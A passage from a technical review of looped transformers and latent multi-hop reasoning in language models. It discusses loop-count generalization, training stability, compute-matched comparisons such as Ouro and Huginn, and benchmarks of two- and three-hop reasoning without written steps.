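Here $\delta$ is the average squared error that remains after $3^K$ steps, and $\kappa$ is the average number of connected pieces minus one. The loss is smallest at $q = \kappa/(\kappa+\delta)$. Since $q = \gamma^{(3^K-1)/2}$, this gives

$$\gamma = \left(1 + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}\right)^{-2/(3^K-1)}.$$

Suppose training uses $K = 3$ loops and $\delta/\kappa$ is 0.01. Then $\gamma$ is about 0.9992, but its exponent roughly triples with every loop.

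| Loops | Steps of the random walk | Weight of the graph-dependent part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 99% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% |
| 6 | 729 | 76% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 43% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 8% |

The model marks two nodes as connected when their entry in $H_t$, scaled by their diagonal entries, is above one half. In a graph with two separate pieces of equal size, where the walk has already spread evenly within each piece, two nodes in different pieces score $(1-w)/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the graph-dependent part. This score is 0.14 after six loops, 0.40 after seven and 0.85 after eight, so after the eighth loop the model wrongly marks nodes in different pieces as connected.

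Too few loops cause the opposite error, where distant nodes in the same piece still score too low. The useful loop counts therefore fall within a range. The minimum depends on the test graph, and the maximum depends on both the test graph and how much error remained in training.

Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on separate paths of four nodes and tested it on two paths of 16. After six loops, it classified every pair of nodes correctly. It missed connections with too few loops and reported false ones with too many. By their formula, the range of loop counts guaranteed to work starts at about 5.5 for these paths, so six is the smallest whole number in it. The threshold accounts for part of this requirement. Nodes on a 16-node path are at most 15 steps apart, which three loops cover, but the walk takes much longer to spread evenly.

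More training loops leave less error, which brings $\gamma$ closer to one and widens the window. When trained on 21-node paths with four, five or six loops, the model could handle paths of up to 32, 96 or 1,549 nodes, respectively. With seven training loops, it solved the longest paths tested, which had 4,096 nodes. Yang and colleagues chose the number of test loops after seeing the results, so these figures show what the weights could do with a good stopping rule.

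Training with more loops can also make learning harder. If $\gamma$ starts at 0.96, six loops leave the graph-dependent part with less than a millionth of its weight, and the training signal nearly disappears. Gradient descent from this starting value, given equal compute, reached the best ratio with up to four loops but made almost no progress with six or eight. Starting $\gamma$ closer to one made training with more loops effective.

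The model has no softmax, feed-forward sublayer or residual connection, and the proof assumes exact averages over the training distribution and symmetric starting weights. This analysis shows how a tiny bias can grow into overthinking, but other looped transformers may fail for different reasons.

### What goes wrong on long chains

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined looped models trained following the methods of either Fan and colleagues or Kohli and colleagues. Both kinds trained on chains of up to 11 relations and learned to handle longer ones, but by different mechanisms.

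Fan and colleagues' method re-injects the input and matches the number of loops to the input's length. A model using this method kept the current entity at the position where it would give its answer. In each loop, it attended to the next relation and updated the entity. When Liang and colleagues replaced this entity with one from another chain, the model applied the next relation from the original chain to the new entity.

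With Kohli and colleagues' method, which uses random loop counts and no re-injection, the entity found at each hop instead appeared at the position of the corresponding relation, and the next position used it for the next hop. The two methods also differ in normalization and other details, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the mechanism.

In both models, a vector could contain the right information in a form that the next step couldn't use. In the second model, a probability-based score for the next hop was 0.650 just after the model computed an entity. The score fell to 0.038 after the entity's vector had gone through more loops, although the entity was still readable 97% of the time. Adding one fixed direction to the older vector raised the score to 0.698. Finding the correct intermediate result with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model can continue from it.

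Both mechanisms became unreliable on long chains. In the first model, longer inputs degraded the state at the answer position, even for hops that were no further along the chain. On 30-token inputs, the model made the correct next hop only 5.5% of the time for relations 12 to 19. Replacing this state with the one from a run on only the first 20 tokens raised this to 83.6%. On 29-hop chains, the second model's peak confidence in the correct entity fell from 0.98 at the fifth hop to 0.71 at the sixteenth.

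Neither model reliably recovered from mistakes. The first overwrites its earlier entities, while the second may keep them, but in a form it can no longer use for the next hop. Errors also became more likely with depth, so accuracy can fall faster than in Dziri and colleagues' calculation, which assumes a constant error rate per step.

### Correct answers without every step

Good results on longer problems don't prove that a looped model follows every step. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies the current number by a given factor, adds one and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. If the modulus is 50 and the factor is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31. A model that has this factor in advance can get the right result without distinguishing 3 from 8.

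With modulus 50, models gave correct answers on longer sequences even when probes could barely recover the early intermediate numbers. With prime moduli, where distinct numbers stay distinct, generalization usually failed, except in the first model with modulus 11, whose intermediate numbers were much easier to recover. A model can solve a task like the modulus-50 one correctly by discarding distinctions that no longer affect the answer, so success there is weak evidence that it can carry a full state through a long chain.

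In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' task, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. But activation patching on a 60-hop example showed that the model's answer depended mainly on the last few relations, because different starting points often led to the same final entity. After the researchers switched to one-to-one relations, a model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops and reached 24 with extra loops.

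### How much of the gap looping closes

Whether looping helps depends partly on what the looped model is compared with. Running a block eight times takes about eight times as much computation as running it once, so a comparison at equal parameter count gives the looped model an advantage. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about large language models.

| Comparison | Depth | Parameters in the layers | Computation per pass |
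|---|---|---|---|
| Sesodia and colleagues: 4 layers × 8 loops against 32 layers | Equal | Looped model has an eighth | Equal |
| Kohli and colleagues: 4 layers × 2, 4 or 6 loops against 8, 16 or 24 layers | Equal | Looped model has a half to a sixth | Equal |
| Fan and colleagues: one block against 20 blocks | Similar on the longest training problems | Looped model has a twentieth | Similar on the longest training problems |
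| Kohli and colleagues: 4 layers × 2 to 8 loops against 4 layers | Looped model is deeper | Equal | Looped model uses 2 to 8 times as much |

The first three comparisons are the most informative, because the ordinary model has at least as much capacity as the looped one. In the second, ordinary models learned fewer hops than looped models of the same depth and did not generalize to longer chains. Only Sesodia and colleagues clearly matched the whole training run, but only their looped model had an encoding of the loop number and output weights that started at zero, which might explain some of its tolerance of high learning rates.

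On tasks that repeat a single update, looping seems to narrow the gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn, but not to close it. On a 32-node cycle, where hops backwards no longer provide a shortcut, Sesodia and colleagues' looped model learned 6, 0 and 1 hops in three runs, while the ordinary model learned only one hop in each. A looped model with 32 layers' worth of computation should be able to represent many more. Fan, Kohli, Sesodia and their colleagues all began training with short problems, so looping did not remove the need for a curriculum.

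The procedures these models learned can also be slow. A model that makes one update per loop needs as many loops as there are updates. On a long sequence, merging the updates in pairs would take far fewer loops.

Most of these tasks also have only one possible next step. The main exception is connectivity in Yang and colleagues' simplified model, but it doesn't require choosing between branches. Saparov and colleagues suggested that looping might help transformers learn to search larger graphs, but these experiments don't test that.

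## Does reusing layers help language models reason?

Looped language models do better on reasoning tests than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. When both use the same amount of computation, looped models usually predict text less well, but some have matched or beaten ordinary models on mathematics and simple reasoning. There is little evidence so far that their loops carry out long chains of reasoning.

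### Depth without extra parameters

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of depth and parameter count. They trained a 24-layer language model with about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They also trained models with fewer layers, applying those layers either once or enough times to match the 24-layer model's depth and computation.

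The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent. Closed-book questions test remembered facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
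| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping closed less than half of the perplexity gap between the short models and the 24-layer one, and about the same share of the gap on remembered facts. It helped much more with open-book questions and mathematics. Every looped model beat the 24-layer model on the reasoning primitives.

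The primitives are very simple, however. In a typical problem, a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, and the model must find d. None of the problems requires following more than one link between variables, so the scores can't show whether a model can repeat a step many times.

Saunshi and colleagues also compared models at points in training where their perplexity was equal. The looped models were no better at recalling facts, but they did better on open-book questions and mathematics. An unlooped model of equal depth can represent everything a looped model can, so the advantage must come from the solutions that training reaches.

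In another supporting experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made each block of four layers similar to the next, without forcing them to be identical. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, with almost no change in perplexity. The gain was smaller with other block sizes, which gave between 31.0% and 32.8%, and a weaker penalty reduced accuracy on the primitives.

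The "latent thoughts" in the paper's title are the updates that a looped transformer makes on each pass. Saunshi and colleagues proved that $T$ loops can simulate $T$ steps of chain of thought, but trained models may use their loops differently.

### More loops after training

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a larger model, Huginn, so that users could choose the number of loops afterwards. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, of which two process the input, four form the loop and two produce the output. With 32 loops, the total depth is $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

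The loop starts from a random state and receives the input again on every pass. The number of loops varied randomly during training and averaged 32, though it was usually somewhat lower and occasionally much higher. To save memory, the researchers computed gradients through only the last eight loops. The model trained on 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 35% with one loop, 57% with four, 66% with eight and 70% with 32. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. The model also wrote out its working on GSM8K, so this score reflects both looping and chain of thought.

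The number of useful loops depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra loops to take in more information from the examples.

Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, the model's results improved greatly with 32 loops but hardly changed with one, so the improvement depended on looping. The model was rarely trained with so few loops, though, so its one-loop results don't show that an ordinary shallow model would have stopped improving.

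Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, found a firmer limit on extra loops. They trained language models with different average numbers of loops and tested them with up to 24. The gains stopped near the number used in training. The loss after $T$ loops closely followed

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z e^{-zT/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of training loops, $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss the model approaches, and $Z$ and $z$ are constants. Training with more loops lowers $L_\infty$, but a model trained with twice as many loops also needs twice as many to get equally close to it.

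This differs from the toy tasks, where extra loops let some models solve longer problems than those they were trained on. Average loss on text may not reveal similar gains, because most tokens probably don't need a longer computation. But a looped language model won't necessarily keep improving as it runs more loops.

### Matching larger models

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and several universities applied the idea to much more data. They trained Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both models run all their layers four times.

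The smaller Ouro model scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters, scored 59.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored 67.4%, below Qwen3 4B's 73.2%. The larger Ouro model also beat Qwen3 8B on MATH500 but not on MMLU.

The extra compute Ouro used for looping in training doesn't explain this result. Qwen3 4B used more than twice as much training compute as the smaller Ouro model, estimated roughly as parameters times training tokens times loops. But the training data could explain it, because Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The comparison can't separate the effect of this data from that of looping.

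In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues also found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but that looped models were much better at combining facts. The storage result agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' finding that looping does little for memory.

Ouro still used written reasoning alongside looping. After further training on worked solutions, the 2.6-billion-parameter version solved 64.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, on its first attempt, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3 8B. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, Ouro scored 76.4% and Qwen3 8B scored 75.3%.

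*Teaching pretrained language models to think deeper with retrofitted recurrence* (McLeish et al., 2025) and a 2026 method called LoopUS both convert ordinary pretrained models into looped ones, according to Gao and colleagues. This avoids training a looped model from scratch.

### Keeping the loop stable

A looped model can train badly or fail to use its loop. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train one that used it. In the first run, repeated mixing made the vectors at all positions nearly identical, so the model could no longer tell tokens apart. The second run recovered from this, but the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its perplexity was the same with one loop as with 32. The third run succeeded with different normalization and a lower learning rate.

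The second failure is another example of a model that could represent a deeper computation but did not learn one. The loss still fell during that run, so anyone who looked only at the loss might have missed the problem.

Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but reduced the number to four because of sudden jumps in the loss. They also found that looped models needed lower learning rates than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. Sesodia and colleagues had found that small looped models could be trained at higher rates than ordinary models, but the ordinary models in that comparison had equal depth and are hard to train for other reasons.

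Prairie and colleagues traced one kind of instability to the way the model carries its state from one loop to the next. They write the update as

$$h_{t+1} = \bar{A} h_t + \bar{B} e + \bar{R}(h_t, e),$$

where $h_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $e$ is the embedded input, and $\bar{R}$ contains the work of the transformer layers. If we ignore $\bar{R}$, each loop multiplies the old state by $\bar{A}$. In the simplest case, $\bar{A}$ is a single number. If it is 1.1, the old state grows 21-fold over 32 loops. If it is 0.9, the old state shrinks to about 3% of its original size, while the input continues to enter through $\bar{B}e$.

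Earlier models either fixed this multiplier at 1 or learned it as an unrestricted matrix. In the runs that failed, the learned matrix could make the state grow. Parcae instead gives each entry of the vector its own multiplier, constrained to stay between 0 and 1.

Prairie and colleagues tested five learning rates. The unmodified looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalization at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five. The stability calculation leaves out the transformer layers, so it can't guarantee that the full model is stable, but the experiments support the calculation.

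### What a loop is worth

The main objection to looped models is that they save parameters but not computation, and separate blocks could store more information for the same amount of computation. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, which uses four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

By the same rule, they compare Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter model. That figure is too high, because fewer than half of Huginn's parameters are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn took about as much computation per training token as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. On that estimate, its total training compute was close to that of OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained on five times as many tokens. OLMo 2 scored 66% on GSM8K with written working, compared with Huginn's 42%, although the two models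 also differed in their data and learning-rate schedules.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured more carefully how much sharing layers hurts performance. They trained 116 models, all with a total depth of 20 layers. In the looped models, two layers at each end ran once, and the middle 16 was an eight-layer block run twice, a four-layer block run four times or a two-layer block run eight times. Models of the same width used nearly the same computation per token.

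They fitted a formula in which a looped model has the effective parameter count

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number inside it, and $r$ is the number of loops. The exponent $\varphi$ would be 1 if repeating a block helped as much as adding a new one, and 0 if repeating it didn't help at all. The best fit was $\varphi = 0.46$, so running a block four times helped as much as having $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ different blocks.

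For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it took as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion. The disadvantage grew with the number of loops and was about as large in a later test with roughly 20 times as much compute.

The exponent also depends on design and training. Computing gradients through only half of the loops, a shortcut similar to Geiping and colleagues', lowered $\varphi$ to 0.38. The models still predicted text better for the same compute, because the saved compute was used to train on more data, but each loop contributed less. Adding a second channel to carry information between loops raised $\varphi$ to 0.65. Models with two loops then matched or beat the ordinary ones at some budgets, although the ordinary models lacked the extra channel.

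These results are about predicting text. On mathematics and reasoning primitives, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models. Their largest runs used about a quarter as much compute as Saunshi and colleagues' 24-layer model, so they may have been too small to show an advantage. But so far, few experiments support the claim that looping improves reasoning at equal compute.

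### Two loops and faster hardware

Gao and colleagues tried to answer the objection with Loopie, a looped model that runs each layer twice. Like many recent models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, 2 billion out of 20 billion. They compared it with an ordinary model that uses 3 billion out of 30 billion.

Gao and colleagues began by cutting the ordinary model from 48 layers to 24 and running each one twice. This left the computation about the same but halved the memory needed for intermediate results during training. Each processor could then handle twice as many examples at once, which made better use of the hardware. They used the time saved to train a wider model with 27 layers.

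Each training step then took as long as a step of the ordinary model. Loopie was behind at first, but it overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. The comparison used the average score on eight benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning.

The comparison also matched the two models only on training time. Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie did about 42% more computation in its transformer layers. Equal training time may be the right comparison for a developer with a fixed number of chips, but the result doesn't show that looping makes better use of each operation. The advantage might also be smaller on hardware that already runs the ordinary model efficiently.

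Gao and colleagues chose two loops for Loopie because further loops helped much less. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving to the next, whereas most looped models run the whole block and then return to its first layer. In a smaller model, Loopie's order gave better results after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

Loopie applies its layers in an order that never returns to the early ones within a forward pass. It therefore lacks one possible advantage of looping, which Kohli and colleagues' models used to answer two-step questions. Loopie's success is better evidence that sharing parameters helps than that repeating a reasoning procedure does.

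Researchers at Google and ByteDance have helped develop and test looped language models, but this doesn't show that either company uses recurrent depth in its leading products.

### Memory, data and easy tokens

A looped model can still be worth its computation when memory is scarce. The smaller Ouro model stores only 1.4 billion parameters, which matters on a phone or a small server, though it takes about as much computation to run as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion. Fewer parameters also mean less data to send between processors during training.

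Besides its parameters, a transformer stores keys and values for every token it has read, because later tokens will need them. Each loop produces new keys and values, so four loops can take four times as much of this memory as one. Geiping and colleagues reduced this memory use by keeping the entries from only a few loops and overwriting the rest. With room for entries from four loops, their model did no worse on a test of conversation.

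Looping can also help a model learn more from limited data, at least when its parameter count is fixed. Prairie and colleagues found that the best way to use extra compute was to increase both loops and tokens. With ten times the compute, the best number of loops rose about 2.5-fold and the best number of tokens about sixfold. Models without loops often did better on benchmarks at small compute budgets, but at the largest budget for the 370-million-parameter model, looping raised the average benchmark score from 18.1 to 20.1.

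When Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models of the same depth on the same data, the larger, ordinary models predicted text better, so looping doesn't make a model more data-efficient than a larger one. Looping helps mainly when a developer has spare compute but can't add more parameters.

A looped model can also save computation by stopping early on easy tokens. Ouro has a gate that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. Suppose these probabilities are 20%, 50% and 50% for the first three loops. The total chance of having stopped is then 20% after one loop, 60% after two and 80% after three. The model stops once this total reaches a threshold set by the user, so with a threshold of 50% it stops after two loops.

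Without a special rule in training, the gate tends to choose the maximum number of loops. Later loops usually predict better, so they receive more weight in training and improve further, and the gate then chooses them even more often. Zhu and colleagues counteracted this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices across different numbers of loops. They then trained it separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the loss.

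Geiping and colleagues' model could stop looping early without a trained gate. The loop ended when another pass barely changed the predicted probabilities, and the model's score in conversations fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics, so the number of loops didn't simply follow the difficulty of the reasoning.

Variable depth also causes practical problems. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, but their software for generating answers quickly was designed for models in which every token takes the same path. Training with four loops for every token avoided this problem but didn't improve the model either. They suggest that small models may have had little left to gain after so much training on worked solutions.

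### What happens inside the loops

If a looped language model reasons one step at a time, its intermediate vectors might contain the result of each step in turn. Researchers can look for these results with a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate vectors to show which token they would predict. Sesodia and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues used this kind of method on Huginn in 2025 and found little evidence of a chain of reasoning with one step per loop.

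In Sesodia and colleagues' toy models, by contrast, the nodes along a path became readable one after another. But ordinary text rarely has a single correct series of intermediate results, so researchers don't know exactly what to look for. A logit lens can also miss information that isn't in the form of a likely next token.

According to Sesodia and colleagues, Blayney and colleagues found in 2026 that trained looped models settle into cycles. In a four-layer block, for example, the state would still change from layer to layer, but each layer would produce nearly the same result as on the previous loop. Within each cycle, the layers repeated stages of processing similar to those in an ordinary transformer. In 2025, Pappone and colleagues described a related pattern in which small refinements occur within the loop on top of a larger, slower drift.

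A model that settles in this way may do useful serial work before it settles, but further loops would then change little. This would fit the limit Prairie and colleagues found on extra loops and explain why stopping early reduces the performance of Geiping and colleagues' model so little.

Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens in Huginn took much longer than others to converge, especially in the key part of a question. On prompts that involved numbers, the state sometimes moved in circular patterns they call orbits. These patterns show that the computation depends on the content of the text, but researchers would need activation patching or a similar test to show that an orbit carries out arithmetic.

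## How many reasoning steps do language models take without writing them down?

In a test from early 2026 that required language models to answer immediately, the best model correctly answered 60% of questions that chained two facts and 34% of those that chained three. With four facts, no model did much better than guessing. Models have improved a lot on such questions since 2023, and at least some of the improvement seems to come from better use of their layers and better recall of facts rather than added depth.

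### Answering at once

The question "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" takes two steps to answer. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that answers "radon" without writing anything in between has to find the number 86 within its layers and then use it to look up the element. Researchers call this latent reasoning and call the intermediate result, here 86, the bridge.

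As with the question about John Lennon's spouse, the bridge has to appear before the layer that stores the second fact. If a model with 80 layers looks up element 86 in layer 50, it can use a bridge that appears by layer 30 but not one that first appears at layer 60.

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because texts about Johansson often mention it or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. They therefore left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

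Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, took similar precautions with questions about elements, US states, award winners and ages at death. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most likely one scores below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided steps that hardly count as hops, such as getting from "the 17th US president" to Andrew Johnson, because the phrase is practically another name for him. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and it knew 99.7% of the individual facts. Its failures without written steps must therefore come mostly from failing to combine the facts.

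### Why the second hop fails

Early studies found that models often completed only the first hop. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes work from 2024 in which Sohee Yang and colleagues gave models prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The models internally identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but there was weaker evidence that they then used his identity to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first hop but hardly any better at the second.

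Biran and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models compute the bridge in early layers and do the second lookup in later ones. When they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, models could answer up to 66% of the questions they had got wrong. This suggests that the models had often computed the bridge only after the layers that could use it.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of them. By layer 5, the bridge (the answer to the first step) was readable at the token for the first relation, and in later layers the final answer became readable at the token for the second relation.

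The model learned to answer new questions if their second fact had already served as a second step in training, even when it had seen the first fact only on its own. But if it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

The cause is that training on single facts doesn't train the upper layers to look facts up. If the model sees only "the spouse of A is B", the lower layers have found B by layer 5, and the upper layers just convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a single matrix multiplication could reproduce this conversion almost perfectly. But when A is the bridge in a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up B from A.

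Two fixes supported this account. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, with vectors from the lower layers as input, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. Accuracy also rose when they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four and ran the data through twice, which fits Kohli and colleagues' results with looped models.

But looping doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop* that after one loop the bridge entity could be almost perfectly readable while its vector still differed a lot from the input vector for the same entity. Liang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on longer chains.

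### Facts learned apart

Composition can also take much longer to learn than the facts themselves. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers on invented facts for far longer than it took to fit the training data. At first the models only memorized the two-step questions, but much later they began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed jump called grokking. They still failed to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-step question during training.

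*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) removed this failure in an ordinary eight-layer transformer by changing only the training data. The new data included a second copy of each single fact, with a placeholder token that shifted the fact to the position of the second step in a two-step question. After long training, accuracy on questions built from the facts that had previously caused errors rose from near zero to 100%.

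The model didn't learn to compose facts at all unless the new format was combined with ordinary two-step questions. The method also failed when only the facts missing from those questions appeared in the new format, so the model apparently needed familiar facts in both formats to connect them. The result shows that a standard transformer can learn the general procedure, but the experiment used only 200 entities and two hops.

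Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters could almost always give a person's birthday or closest friend, but scored near 0% when asked for that friend's birthday. Adding two-step examples to pretraining raised accuracy to as much as 76% for people who appeared in such examples. For everyone else, accuracy never exceeded 2% with any of the nine kinds of examples the researchers tried.

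Examples that left the friend out helped, but examples that named the friend did not help on their own, so practice at writing the step down did not teach the model to do it silently. Even for people who appeared in two-step examples, accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1% or 2%.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Venuto and Venuto held out individual facts about entities that usually appeared in many other two-step questions, whereas Karmim and colleagues held out whole people and didn't try the placeholder format.

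How well large pretrained models reason with a fact also depends on how they learned it. Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, which the paper's original title called "the two-hop curse", but they could succeed when one of the facts was real. This may be because real facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, including some that use them as a second step. Tests with newly taught facts may therefore underestimate what a model can do with facts it learned in pretraining.

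### The price of another hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues measured how much training data longer chains require. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as instructor or employer. The training data included all the facts and a sample of the possible questions. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

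| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed | Questions needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column counts only full-length questions. The curriculum also included up to 132,000 shorter ones, which came first. Mixing the shorter questions in from the start helped much less, and four hops still took two million questions.

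The number of possible questions grows 20-fold with each hop, because any of the 20 relations can come next. This growth seems to be why questions with more hops take more training examples to learn. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. It still had to chain four facts, but it had far fewer combinations of relations to learn.

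Questions with more hops also took more layers. On a smaller set of facts, accuracy first passed 90% with three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Probes and activation patching on a model that had learned four hops showed that it looked up the people one after another in successively deeper layers, all at the last token of the question.

For long chains, the doubling trick would need fewer layers than following one person through the chain, but it would take much more space because the model would have to merge relations into tables with an entry for every person.

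Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity, then for some sets of relations a transformer needs at least

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for $k$ hops, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the vector length and $H$ the number of heads. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of their GPT-2 model, this comes to one layer for every 1.2 million hops. The bound confirms that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it can't explain why two layers were too few for two. Better evidence for that comes from the trained models.

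### What the later layers do

If large language models worked through chains in this way, they should use later layers for longer chains. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and didn't find it.

Researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how the rest of the computation changed. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on other layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens. The second half still mattered for the current prediction. It seems to mostly adjust the probabilities of candidate tokens, rather than compute results for other layers to build on.

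Csordás and colleagues then calculated the average depth of the influential layers for questions of different difficulty. The average depth didn't increase with the number of hops or with the difficulty of maths problems.

They also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters by training linear maps from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The larger model seems to spread similar processing over more layers in smaller steps.

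*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason in writing, also underuse their depth.

The models may still compute in sequence in some cases. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples at each level of difficulty, and averaging over layers could hide a few layers that carry out a second lookup. A model that can't chain the facts would also show no extra depth on longer chains. When the same researchers trained models from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps did use deeper layers, especially in a model that shared weights between layers. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn to use their depth this way, but pretraining on general text may reward this only weakly.

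### Two hops, then three

Greenblatt's results give the clearest picture of how larger models have improved. The table shows accuracy in percent when models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7 | 3.9 | Near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31 | 7 | Near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60 | 34 | Near chance |

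Only Gemini 3 Pro answered two-hop questions correctly at least half the time, and no model did so on three-hop questions. Newer models weren't always better, as Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. To discourage reasoning, Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, allowed at most 20 tokens and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results at slightly under 10%. The model's failure on four-hop questions is some evidence against this, since written reasoning would have made them easy.

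That failure is also more abrupt than a constant error rate per link would predict. If Gemini 3 Pro got each link between two facts right 60% of the time, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions, well above chance. The model may be running out of usable layers, but the longer questions also use different combinations of facts, and those combinations could be harder for other reasons.

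These measurements are almost a year old, and newer models may do better. Smaller models still struggle, even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), published in November, tested whether models could read short statements and follow one link to find a person's year of birth. Guessing would give 33.3%. Even after training on a trillion tokens, only the transformers with eight billion parameters clearly beat this, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

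### What filler adds
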